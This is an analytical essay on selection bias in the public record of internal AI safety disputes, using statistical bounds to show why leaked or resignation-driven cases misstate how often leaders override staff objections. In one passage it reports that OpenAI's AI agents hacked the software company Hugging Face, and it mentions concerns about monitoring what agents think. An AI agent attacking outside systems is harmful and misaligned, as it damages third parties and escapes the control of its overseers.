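# Selection bias in the public record of internal AI safety disputes

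## What is publicly known and what is being estimated

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable AI models. People who work there sometimes tell their leaders that it would be unsafe to take a planned step, such as releasing a model, starting a new training run or changing what outside evaluators may see. Leaders then change the plan or go ahead with it. Outsiders hear about some of these disputes, usually because someone has resigned, lost a job or talked to a reporter, but never hear about others.

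A well-documented public episode can show that leaders have gone ahead over an objection, but not how often they do. Estimating that frequency requires a count of all the objections, including the ones that ended quietly, and nobody outside the companies is known to have that count.

### Terms

An *objection* is a safety concern that an employee, a team or a board member raises with someone who has power over the decision. An engineer who tells the head of research that a model needs another month of testing has raised an objection, but telling only a friend doesn't count. An *override* is a decision to go ahead despite an objection without acting on the concern, as when the company releases the model on the planned date and runs no further tests. An *accommodation* is a decision that leaders change, delay or drop because of an objection, for instance by holding the model back for the full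 month. A *partial accommodation* meets only part of the objection, as when the company waits a week and runs only the most urgent tests.

The *override rate* is the share of all objections that leaders override. If staff raise 200 objections in a year and leaders override 50, the rate is 25 percent. The *denominator* is the total number of objections raised, here 200.

*Selection bias* is error that arises when the chance of seeing a case depends on the quantity being estimated. Suppose that 50 of the 200 objections ended in an override, and that people who lose an argument complain in public more often than people who win one. If outsiders heard of only twelve objections, nine of which ended in an override, they would see an override rate of 75 percent when the true rate was 25 percent. *Survivorship bias* is error that arises from studying only the people who remain, or only the cases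 that lasted long enough to be seen. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most economically valuable work) had shrunk from about 30 to about 16. A survey of the remaining 16 would have missed nearly half the people whose objections it was meant to count.

These definitions don't settle how to count objections. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of several AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. The letter could count as one objection or as more than 1,300. Repeated objections are also hard to count. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a Transformer article by a reporter who has worked extensively with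 whistleblowers, says that they usually raise a concern informally, generally more than once, and that almost all then try an official channel without success before they approach the media or legislators. That history could count as a single objection or as four.

Calling a policy change an accommodation also requires knowing what caused it, and the parties may disagree about that. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's positions follow from what it sees in its own technology. If the spokesperson is right, the change was not an accommodation.

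Firing someone who raised a safety objection also does not by itself show whether leaders overrode the objection. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 and then said it "strongly" agreed with the recommendations they had sent to its safety leadership, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

### Why an override is not by itself a fault

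Some objections are mistaken, since a tester can misread a result, or be right about a danger but wrong about the remedy. A company that accepted every objection would give each employee a veto over every release, so a good decision process rejects some objections. How many it should reject depends on how large the risks are, and experts disagree about that. Goldman cites three prominent AI researchers, Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who consider the focus on AI as a threat to humanity overhyped. If they are right, many decisions to override objections would have been sound.

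People at the same company can also use safety to argue for opposite policies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem of controlling the most advanced models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. One proposal was to keep the strongest models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

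Nolan quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, describing colleagues there as "locked in a race to get there first," on the theory that no rival would act as responsibly. An employee who accepts that theory could object on safety grounds to a pause that another employee demands, also on safety grounds. Leaders would then have to override one of them, at least in part. The override rate describes how leaders respond to objections, but judging those responses requires knowledge of the risk and of what the leaders knew at the time.

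### The missing denominator

The records of a company's internal reporting channel would be the closest thing to a register of objections. No major AI company publishes figures from such a channel, according to *AI Companies*, a ratings page by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry. AIWI asks for figures such as the number of reports, their outcomes and the share of people who made reports and later left. By comparison, AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 percent published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

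OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. Anthropic published a partial one in December 2025, covering suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) welcomed Anthropic's promise to monitor how the policy works and noted that the company had once shared usage information informally, in a review with the nonprofit evaluator METR. Four of the six companies on AIWI's list had still not published their policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave every company it assessed a zero for regularly measuring report outcomes, retaliation and reporter satisfaction. These zeros may reflect secrecy as much as a lack of tracking, since an outside assessor can credit only what a company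 reveals.

Even full publication would leave a gap, because hotline counts include only formal reports and people tend to raise concerns informally first. An engineer who wants another month of testing will probably ask for it in a meeting or a chat thread, where no compliance officer logs the request.

### How an objection becomes public

Seven routes lead from a private objection to the public record.

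The most familiar public record of a dispute is the resignation statement, in which the objector explains why he or she left. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of future superhuman systems, wrote when he left in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within the same week in February 2026. Sometimes no such explanation reaches the reader. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* mentions that Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 with a few colleagues and co-founded Anthropic the following year, but gives no reason.

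When a company fires someone, the two sides may then dispute the grounds. OpenAI dismissed researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, but he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 told the Wall Street Journal that they had objected inside the company to possible new model designs that would be harder to understand or control. The article appears in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

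People who leak can keep their jobs and usually stay anonymous, as Mills's sources did. People who sign an open letter also stay in their jobs, and signing as a group gives them some protection. Company disclosure is the route most likely to reveal that a company accommodated a safety concern, because leaders have a reason to publicize caution. For example, OpenAI announced in autumn 2026 that it was scrapping the release of a next-generation model after researchers raised safety concerns in internal testing, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI companys culture is broken*. That article is a repost, so it is weak evidence that the concerns caused the decision. The account is consistent with an OpenAI spokesperson's statement in Financial Express' *'Not nearly careful enough'* that the company will "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow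 down."

Disputing parties have the least control over what emerges through court evidence and outside investigations, though they keep some. A settlement can end a case before a trial brings out the documents. AIWI notes that Google settled litigation over an alleged wrongful dismissal for speaking up about research misconduct. Investigators depend on access. OpenAI let the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examine internal records after its AI agents hacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the Hindustan Times, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share from a separate pilot with the same two groups.

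The ten episodes below illustrate these routes. They are not a sample: nobody drew them at random or from a complete list.

| Year | Company | Route | Who spoke or acted | Reported outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | OpenAI | Departure: resignation | Dario Amodei and colleagues | They co-founded Anthropic in 2021 | Mint |
| 2023 | OpenAI | Departure: firing | Board of directors | CEO Sam Altman soon returned; three safety-focused board members lost their seats | Goldman |
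| 2024 | OpenAI | Departure: firing | Leopold Aschenbrenner | He denied the alleged leak | Free Press Journal |
| 2024 | OpenAI | Departure: resignation | Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI dissolved Leike's team and formed a safety committee | Goldman |
| 2026 (Feb.) | OpenAI, Anthropic | Departure: resignation | Safety researchers | They left within the same week | Barrett |
| 2026 (July) | Several | Open letter | More than 1,300 staff | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, partly in response | Nolan |
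| 2026 (Sept.) | Anthropic | Departure: resignation | Jacob Coxon | Two serving colleagues publicly backed some of his claims | Nolan |
| 2026 (autumn) | OpenAI | Company disclosure | Researchers testing a model | OpenAI scrapped the release | Formosa Deportiva |
| 2026 (Oct.) | OpenAI | Departure: firing | Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang | The two sides dispute the reason | KJZZ |
| 2026 (Nov.) | OpenAI, Anthropic | Leak | More than two dozen unnamed sources | The debate continued; both companies pointed to new precautions | Mills |

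Seven of the ten episodes became public through a departure, but a different choice of episodes would change that count. Adding David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in October 2026, would make it eight of eleven. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a $25 million political donation after researchers criticized the recipient group. If a dispute over political spending counts as a safety objection, including that episode would add another case in which nobody left.

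For most of the departures, the reported outcome is what happened to a person or a team. It is much harder to tell whether leaders changed the disputed decision, and in some cases it is unclear which decision was in dispute. Leike, for example, complained about a company's priorities over several years.

OpenAI appears in nine of the ten rows, counting the July letter, which some of its staff signed. Nolan observes that departing researchers had rarely rebuked Anthropic publicly before Coxon. OpenAI's leaders may override more objections, or its staff may have been more willing to talk, but the table is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

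### Why people want the number

People who worry about AI and have a job offer from one of these companies have to guess the override rate, because the case for accepting often rests on the hope of changing decisions from inside. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, was revised in August 2024, after the spring resignations at OpenAI. The revision suggested that an employee who saw something really harmful could consider organizing complaints, whistleblowing or resigning. It said that in many cases this probably would not make a difference, or could backfire, and that influence over a company's decisions should not be a big reason for taking a job there.

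By late 2026 the mood at 80,000 Hours had shifted. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, its podcast host Rob Wiblin urged staff at AI companies to object "loudly and clearly" and called the record of such pressure "pretty remarkable" given the modest effort behind it. He attributes this to employees who want to do the right thing and companies that fear losing scarce talent. But the record he describes includes the work of journalists and outside advocates, so it is a poor guide to what objections achieve when they stay inside a company. The organization's *What should you do next?* refers to dozens of current and former employees who have used their leverage to shape AI, and names three examples from OpenAI, two of whom had their impact after leaving.

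Misjudging how often leaders override objections can do harm in either direction. Somebody who concludes from the resignation statements that leaders nearly always override them will turn the job down or quit. If the true rate is low, the company then loses an objector its leaders might have listened to. Somebody who guesses too low may take a job expecting influence they won't have, and 80,000 Hours judges that most such roles will speed up the technology.

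## How unequal publicity distorts the apparent override rate

The share of publicly known objections that ended in an override matches the override rate only if overrides and accommodations are equally likely to become public. Otherwise the two numbers can differ, and a few lines of algebra show by how much.

### The formula

Let *t* be the override rate. For now, every objection that leaders don't override counts as an accommodation, so the accommodated share is 1 − *t*. Let *v* be the visibility of overrides, meaning the probability that an override becomes public, and let *a* be the visibility of accommodations.

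If staff raise *N* objections, leaders override *tN* of them, and on average *tvN* of those overrides become public. Leaders accommodate the other (1 − *t*)*N*, and (1 − *t*)*aN* of those become public. The observed override share, *s*, is the number of known overrides divided by the number of all known cases. *N* cancels out, which leaves:

*s* = *tv* / (*tv* + (1 − *t*)*a*)

The relation is simpler in odds. The odds of an override are the number of overrides for each accommodation, so a rate of 30 percent corresponds to odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. In this form the formula becomes:

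true odds = observed odds × *a*/*v*

This correction depends only on how visible overrides are relative to accommodations. If overrides are ten times as visible, the true odds of an override are a tenth of the observed odds, whether outsiders hear of half the overrides or one in a thousand.

Suppose that staff at one company raise 100 objections in a year, and leaders override 30 and accommodate 70. One in ten overrides becomes public (*v* = 0.10), but only one in a hundred accommodations does (*a* = 0.01). On average, outsiders learn of 3 overrides and 0.7 accommodations. Overrides therefore make up 81 percent of the cases they see (3 divided by 3.7), while the true rate is 30 percent. Multiplying the observed odds of 3 to 0.7 by *a*/*v*, which is 0.1, gives odds of about 0.43, equivalent to the true rate of 30 percent.

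The figure of 0.7 public accommodations a year is an average. In a given year the number is zero, one or occasionally more. If each of the 70 accommodations has an independent 1 percent chance of becoming public, the chance that none of them does is about 49 percent. In roughly half of all years, then, someone who followed this company closely would find no accommodations and might conclude that its leaders never listen.

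Collecting more cases of the same kind would not fix the error. Over ten such years, the expected counts rise to 30 and 7, and the share is still 81 percent. Unequal visibility is an identification problem, which the economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes from the statistical imprecision of a limited sample. An identification problem remains however large the sample grows.

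The size of the correction depends heavily on the ratio *v*/*a*. The table below shows the true rate for several values of this ratio when the observed share is 80 percent.

| How many times as visible overrides are (*v*/*a*) | True override rate if the observed share is 80% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 50 | 7% |

Anyone who reports the observed share as the override rate is assuming that the ratio is 1. Statisticians use the term "missing at random" for a closely related assumption, that the unseen cases resemble the seen ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) criticizes this assumption's widespread use as "conventional certitude," Manski's term for an assumption that people generally accept whether or not it is correct.

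Partial accommodations complicate the arithmetic because their visibility may differ from that of overrides and full accommodations. Suppose leaders override 30 objections, partly accommodate 20 and fully accommodate 50, with visibilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. On average, outsiders hear of 3 overrides, 1 partial accommodation and 0.5 full ones, so overrides make up 67 percent of the known cases. Counting partial accommodations as overrides would raise that share to 89 percent, while the true figure on that definition is 50 percent.

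### What happens when a company silences its critics

The company in the first example might gag its critics, for example with a contract that forbids former staff to disparage it. If this halved the visibility of overrides from 0.1 to 0.05 and changed nothing else, the expected number of known overrides would drop from 3 to 1.5, while the expected number of known accommodations would stay at 0.7. The observed share of overrides would then be 1.5 divided by 2.2, or 68 percent.

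Outsiders now know about fewer disputes, yet the share they calculate has moved 13 percentage points closer to the true 30 percent because the gag removed cases only from the over-represented group. For someone who wants to learn what happened in a particular dispute, the gag only removed information.

Reducing the visibility of overrides makes the expected share more accurate only until that visibility reaches 0.01, where the two visibilities match. The expected share would then be exactly right, although outsiders would hear of only one dispute a year on average. If the company reduced the visibility of overrides further, to 0.005, the share would fall to 18 percent and the company would look more receptive than it is.

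If a strict confidentiality contract halved the visibility of both kinds of outcome, the expected counts would be 1.5 and 0.35, and the share would still be 81 percent. The effect of such a contract on the estimate therefore depends on whether it covers only criticism or all news of internal decisions.

The same arithmetic applies when a company lifts a ban on discussing internal disputes publicly. More overrides would become known and the apparent override rate would rise, even if leaders treated objections as they had before. News readers could mistake the new openness for a sign that the company is behaving worse.

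### What four known cases can establish

The correction requires the ratio *a*/*v*, but measuring that ratio requires knowing how many overrides and accommodations stayed private. A cautious analyst therefore has to start without it. *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (Manski, 1988) shows how much one can still conclude.

His example came from a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Researchers interviewed 106 men in December 1985 and looked for them again six months later. They located 64, of whom 21 now had a home, and could not find the other 42. If all 42 missing men were still homeless, the share who had found a home was 21 out of 106, or 20 percent. If all 42 had found one, it was 63 out of 106, or 59 percent. The true share for these men had to lie between those two figures. For a yes-or-no outcome, the width of the range equals the share of people whose outcome is missing.

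Suppose that employees at an AI company raised 100 objections and that outsiders know of 3 overrides and 1 accommodation. Outsiders don't know the outcomes of the other 96, so as far as they can tell, the override rate could be anywhere from 3 percent, if leaders accommodated all 96, to 99 percent, if they overrode all 96.

Manski at least knew that there were 106 men. No such total is available for an AI company, and a larger total makes the range wider. In its statement on the October firings, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said that safety and research debates happened daily. A debate isn't necessarily an objection, and the company had a reason to portray its culture as open. But if staff raised even one objection per working day, the total would be about 250 a year. With the same four known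 cases, the rate could then be anywhere from 1.2 to 99.6 percent.

Any narrower range requires an assumption about the unseen cases. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility, which holds that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. An analyst could guess the outcomes of the 96 missing objections from the four known ones, much as survey researchers fill in missing answers with modelled values. *Inference with Imputed Data* (2022) argues that such values are useful only if the model is close to correct, and that the models commonly lack a credible basis. A model built on four conspicuous cases would have a very weak basis.

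A weaker assumption can still help. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, faced a similar problem early in the pandemic, when health authorities mostly tested people who had symptoms or had been near an infected person. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5 percent of its population. Without assumptions about untested people, the test results barely narrowed the range for how many people had been infected. Manski and Molinari then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. Combined with assumptions about test accuracy, this put the infection rate between 0.1 and 51.7 percent.

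The equivalent assumption here is that an unseen objection is no more likely to have ended in an override than a known one, which means that *v* is at least as large as *a*. With 3 overrides and 1 accommodation known, this assumption lowers the upper limit on the override rate from 99 percent to 75 percent, the share of overrides among the known cases. The lower limit stays at 3 percent.

Under that assumption, the observed share is an upper limit on the true share. Manski and Molinari interpreted early COVID-19 death rates in the same way. In March 2020, the head of the World Health Organization said that about 3.4 percent of people with reported cases had died. Manski and Molinari argued that this figure was an upper limit on the death rate among everyone infected, because many infections went unreported. In Italy a month later, 12.5 percent of people with confirmed infections had died,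 but they calculated that the rate among all infected people could be no higher than 8.6 percent.

This assumption might not hold at some companies. If a company strictly bars critics from speaking publicly and its press office announces every precaution, accommodations might be more visible than overrides. The observed share of overrides would then be a lower bound on the true rate.

An analyst could go further and limit the ratio on both sides. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) took this approach to the infection problem by restricting how selective the testing could have been. Even restricting only the direction of the selection gave considerably narrower ranges than the comparable ones in Manski and Molinari's work. The results were also narrow enough to rule out the suggestion, then circulating, that COVID-19 was about as deadly as flu.

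Suppose overrides were between 2 and 20 times as visible as accommodations. Observed odds of 3 to 1 would then imply an override rate between 13 and 60 percent. This range is useful but rests on very few cases. If one more accommodation became public, the observed odds would fall to 3 to 2 and the range would shift to between 7 and 43 percent.

Manski and Molinari concluded that better data would help more than stronger assumptions, and they urged random testing. Similarly, an auditor could draw objections at random from a company's internal records, so that the outcome has no effect on which cases the auditor sees. If 15 of 50 randomly drawn objections ended in an override, the auditor could estimate the rate at 30 percent, give or take about 13 points. Even hundreds of cases reported in the press might not support an estimate that good. The auditor would still miss any objection that left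 no record.

### Comparing companies and years

Readers may care less about the exact rate than about which company is worse, or whether a company is getting worse. Unequal publicity distorts every company's count of public episodes, so these counts can answer those questions only if the distortion is equally large in each count being compared.

The expected number of known overrides at a company is *N* × *t* × *v*. Dividing one company's count by another's therefore gives the product of three ratios: objections raised, override rates and visibilities. Suppose company A has 6 known overrides and company B has 2. A's leaders may override objections three times as often as B's, but the table gives two other sets of numbers that also fit these counts.

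| | Objections raised | Override rate | Overrides | Visibility of overrides | Known overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates: company A | 150 | 40% | 60 | 0.10 | 6 |
| Equal rates: company B | 100 | 40% | 40 | 0.05 | 2 |
| A overrides less often: company A | 300 | 20% | 60 | 0.10 | 6 |
| A overrides less often: company B | 100 | 40% | 40 | 0.05 | 2 |

In the first pair, the override rates are equal, but A has three times as many known overrides because it has 1.5 times the objections and twice the visibility. In the second pair, A again has three times as many, even though its leaders override objections half as often. Both sets of numbers are plausible, since a company with a large safety staff will probably hear more objections and a famous company attracts more reporters. Dividing each count by the number of employees would correct for company size but not for differences in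 visibility.

Some published comparisons use public episodes. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies, and one of its 37 indicators covers reporting culture and whistleblowing record. The evidence for that indicator includes documented whistleblowing cases, leaks of safety information and departures linked to safety governance. The index lists having few leaks because issues are addressed internally as a best practice. However, a company may have few leaks because it resolves its disputes or because its employees are afraid to leak.

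The index reports no public record of whistleblowing incidents, retaliation or leaks at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. The reviewers still gave all three companies an F for governance and accountability, the category that contains this indicator. The index describes three recent cases at Google, all involving claims before courts or employment tribunals. Two of these concerned a manager's personal conduct, not AI safety. A simple count of cases would make Google look worse than DeepSeek, partly because Google's staff took their complaints to places where reporters could follow them.

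The Future of Life Institute's notes on best practice also propose an anonymized staff survey in which at least 70 percent agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. This would avoid much of the problem because it doesn't depend on anyone leaking or resigning, although the company would have to publish the result.

The worst-case approach shows how little a comparison can establish when many outcomes are missing. In the Minneapolis survey, researchers interviewed 31 women and later located 14 of them, 3 of whom had a home. The share of all 31 women with a home could therefore be anywhere from 10 to 65 percent, compared with 20 to 59 percent for men. The men's rate could have been as much as 49 points higher than the women's or 45 points lower. It would be much harder to rank two AI companies by override rate if almost all their objections were unseen.

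Comparisons between years have the same weakness. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* called the October 2026 firings the latest sign of turmoil inside leading AI companies. Turmoil may well have increased since 2024, but KJZZ reported that the dispute came amid intense public scrutiny of the industry. Scrutiny makes disputes more visible. If visibility doubled between two years and nothing else changed, the expected number of known overrides would double too. Manski and Molinari warned against similar comparisons of infection data, because the criteria for testing may have differed between places and changed over time.

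Delays in disclosure also distort comparisons between years. An objection from 2020 has had six years to surface through a memoir, a lawsuit or a change of heart, while one from September 2026 has had a few weeks. If an analyst dates episodes by when the objection was raised, recent years will look calmer than they were. Dating them by when they became public instead assigns older disputes to later years. Leike's resignation in May 2024 revealed disagreements that had lasted, in his words, "for quite some time," and all of them would count toward 2024.

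The firings may also change future counts of public disputes. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) reproduces a post by Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers. She warned that colleagues who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups "could be next." OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns, but if the remaining staff believe Wang and keep quiet, the company could have fewer public disputes in 2027 without having become more receptive.

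### Are the gravest disputes easier to see?

People who rely on the public record can reasonably reply that the override rate gives a quarrel over the wording of a test report the same weight as a warning that a model could help someone build a weapon. Outsiders mostly care how leaders respond to serious warnings, and disputes over those warnings may be the ones they are most likely to hear about.

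A person who believes a decision endangers many lives has a stronger motive to speak publicly despite the personal consequences. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in 2024, said he gave up equity in OpenAI so that he could criticize the company. Few people would do that over a minor disagreement. Reporters and legislators also take more interest in grave claims. Accommodations may be more visible in grave cases too, because a company that cancels a major model's release will find it hard to avoid giving a reason.

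Aviation offers some support for the premise. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, funds a voluntary and confidential reporting system run by NASA. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and other aviation workers use it to report incidents in which they think safety was compromised. The FAA lists an incident's perceived severity among the factors that may influence whether someone reports it.

A numerical example shows how strong the reply could be. Suppose that 10 of 100 objections are grave, and that leaders override 6 of these and 24 of the other 90, so the overall rate is again 30 percent. Suppose also that four in five grave disputes become public however they end, and that none of the lesser ones do. On average, outsiders would hear of 4.8 overrides and 3.2 accommodations. The public record would then show an override rate of 60 percent, which is twice the overall rate but accurate for grave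 objections.

This reply works only if grave accommodations are about as visible as grave overrides. If only one in ten grave accommodations becomes public, outsiders hear of 4.8 overrides and 0.4 accommodations, and the override share rises to 92 percent. Most of the grave overrides are still on the public record, so the reply would be right about how many there were but wrong about how often leaders override grave objections. A cancelled launch may be hard to hide, but staff can also persuade leaders to drop a plan that nobody outside the company had heard of.

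The chance that a serious dispute becomes public also has to be high in absolute terms. It could be ten times the chance for a trivial dispute and still be only one in ten. Seriousness may even lower the chance, because the most serious disputes often concern unreleased models or security weaknesses, which employees can't describe without revealing confidential details.

Tomek Korbak, another of the three researchers OpenAI fired, wrote in a post reproduced by The Indian Express that he had spent months raising concerns about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. He called such monitoring one of the best tools for catching agents that misbehave. If his account is right, a dispute he considered serious went on for months before his dismissal drew public attention to it. If he had kept his job, outsiders might not have heard about it.

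Judging which disputes were serious is also somewhat circular. Outsiders mostly judge disputes they already know about, and a warning can look more serious after an accident has proved it right or the person who gave it has resigned. If publicity itself makes a dispute look serious, the seriousness of known disputes is weak evidence that serious disputes become known. In a fairer test, someone would rate how serious each objection was when it was raised, before anyone knew the outcome, and later check which objections became public.

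### Several departures from one event

Counts of episodes can also mislead because one event may produce several. Transformer counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had left OpenAI by the time Leike resigned. All eight left in the months after the board failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Five had worked on Superalignment, the team that Leike co-led.

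An analyst can't count these eight departures as eight overrides. Transformer quoted Leike and Kokotajlo giving safety reasons. OpenAI reportedly fired two others over alleged leaks, and the article gave no reason for the remaining four. Even if all eight people had left in protest at the same decision, the analyst would count only one override.

Counting people instead of decisions makes overrides look even more common in the record. An overridden objection can lead to several resignations, each reported separately, while an accommodation for the same group produces at most one announcement. In the example with 3 known overrides and 0.7 known accommodations, if each known override led four people to quit, an analyst who counted every departure as an override would find 12 overrides and 0.7 accommodations, for an observed override share of 94 percent.

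Survey statisticians usually adjust for cases that come in groups by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *r* is the correlation between cases in the same group. If *r* is 0, the cases are independent, and if *r* is 1, each group counts as a single case. Eight departures in one group with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent cases. Nobody knows the right correlation for the OpenAI departures, so 1.8 is only an illustration.

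A single incident can lead to disputes at more than one company. KJZZ reports that the Hugging Face hack contributed to a researcher's resignation at Anthropic, and that two of the three researchers OpenAI later fired had worked on the investigation of the hack. An analyst who treated the resignation and the firings as unrelated would count them as separate evidence of trouble at two companies, although both stemmed partly from one incident at OpenAI. Such an incident can also make later departures more newsworthy, so disputes become more visible just when their number may be rising.

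Grouped cases are still useful for establishing what happened in a single event. If several people saw the event from different positions and did not simply repeat one another, their agreement is stronger evidence about it than one person's account, although it adds little to an estimate of the override rate.

### What a selected case can prove

The way a case became public does not change whether it happened. The FAA makes a similar distinction for its voluntary reports, which it says should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends but are potentially very effective for identifying hazards. If a pilot describes a confusing runway sign, investigators can go and look at it without knowing how many other pilots were confused and said nothing.

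One well-documented case can also refute an absolute claim, however unusual the case and however it came to light. In its October statement, OpenAI wrote, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." One proven firing for raising concerns would make that false, but the October firings do not settle the matter because the two sides dispute the reason for them. Likewise, one proven case of leaders acting on a concern would refute the claim that a company's leaders never listen.

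A case can also show how something went wrong, even if the override rate is unknown. After the failed attempt to remove Altman, an investigation led to his return to OpenAI's board in March 2024. According to Transformer, The Washington Post reported that employees had no way to give the investigators relevant information confidentially. If that is accurate, it is a specific fault that a later inquiry could avoid.

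Known cases also establish a minimum count. doc.surf's *Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, quotes NASA's claim that the system's reports provide "definitive lower-bound estimates" of how often various events occur. It gives the example of 34,404 altitude overshoots (aircraft flying past their assigned altitude) reported from January 1988 through December 1994. The claim needs some care, because the FAA notes that most reports are not investigated, and two people may report the same event. Likewise, three public accounts of AI overrides establish a minimum of three overrides only if each account is verified and describes a different decision.

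Minimum counts can't be used to rank companies, even by total overrides. A company with 6 known overrides might have had 6 in all, while a company with 2 known overrides might have had 60. A rising minimum doesn't establish a trend either, because the cumulative number of verified overrides goes up whenever an old case comes to light, even in a year when leaders accept every objection.

Some decisions don't require a better estimate of the override rate. Manski (2026) argues that policymakers can make reasonable choices without first settling on one of the theories that fit the evidence. If a confidential route to the board is cheap to run and could prevent a serious mistake, it may be worth having whether leaders override 3 percent of objections or 99 percent.

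## Concerns never raised and departures never explained

Correcting for unequal publicity deals only with objections that someone raised. Some concerns are never raised, because the person who has one says nothing, tells only friends, or leaves. An auditor who read every internal record of an objection would still miss these concerns.

Because the override rate counts only objections that staff raised, it could be accurate and still mislead a new employee who wants to know what would happen if she brought up a subject her colleagues have learned to avoid.

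### Staff who expect a refusal

An employee who expects leaders to override an objection has little reason to raise it. If staff predict their leaders well, the objections they hold back are mostly ones that leaders would have overridden. The objections they raise are more likely to succeed, so the override rate is lower than it would be if everyone spoke.

Suppose staff at one company have 200 concerns in a year. If leaders heard them all, they would override 120 and accommodate 80, an override rate of 60 percent. But staff raise 70 of the 80 concerns that leaders would accommodate and only 30 of the 120 that leaders would override. Leaders then override 30 of the 100 concerns they hear, or 30 percent.

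Self-censorship of this kind makes leaders look more receptive, while unequal publicity usually makes them look less so. If overrides were ten times as visible as accommodations, outsiders would calculate that this company overrode 81 percent of objections. That is 51 points above the rate for the objections staff raised, but only 21 points above the rate for all their concerns, including those they never raised. The two errors partly cancel, though outsiders couldn't tell by how much.

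Silence can also hide concerns that leaders would have acted on. A tester may not mention a fault because she assumes a repair is already scheduled. Other employees may stay silent because they have read about a string of resignations and wrongly expect a refusal. If staff hold back the same share of winnable and unwinnable objections, the number of objections falls but the override rate doesn't change.

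Fear of the consequences can keep people quiet even when they think they might win. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves in meetings for fear of damaging their reputations. Some also have contracts that restrict what they can say outside the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that dismissals discourage the people who remain, because almost nobody can prove that a firing was retaliation.

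Unclear rules may add to the fear. The three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations, so that nobody would have to guess what was allowed. The newsletter thezvi quotes this request from their letter.

Fear probably suppresses some objections more than others. Asking for a clearer sentence in a test report carries little risk, while asking leaders to cancel a flagship model could make an employee unpopular with hundreds of colleagues. Leaders are also more likely to refuse to cancel the model than to refuse to change the sentence. If so, fear keeps employees from raising a larger share of the objections that leaders would have rejected, which again lowers the override rate.

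People who are guarded in public may still be blunt with their leaders. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, said that people had long avoided speaking too publicly because they were scared of seeming alarmist, according to a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers also choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Such caution makes objections less visible but doesn't reduce how many staff raise.

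### Concerns that stay among colleagues

When Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Another wrote that he had taken "the group chat public." The Irish Times reported similar conversations at OpenAI, Meta and Google, in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners.

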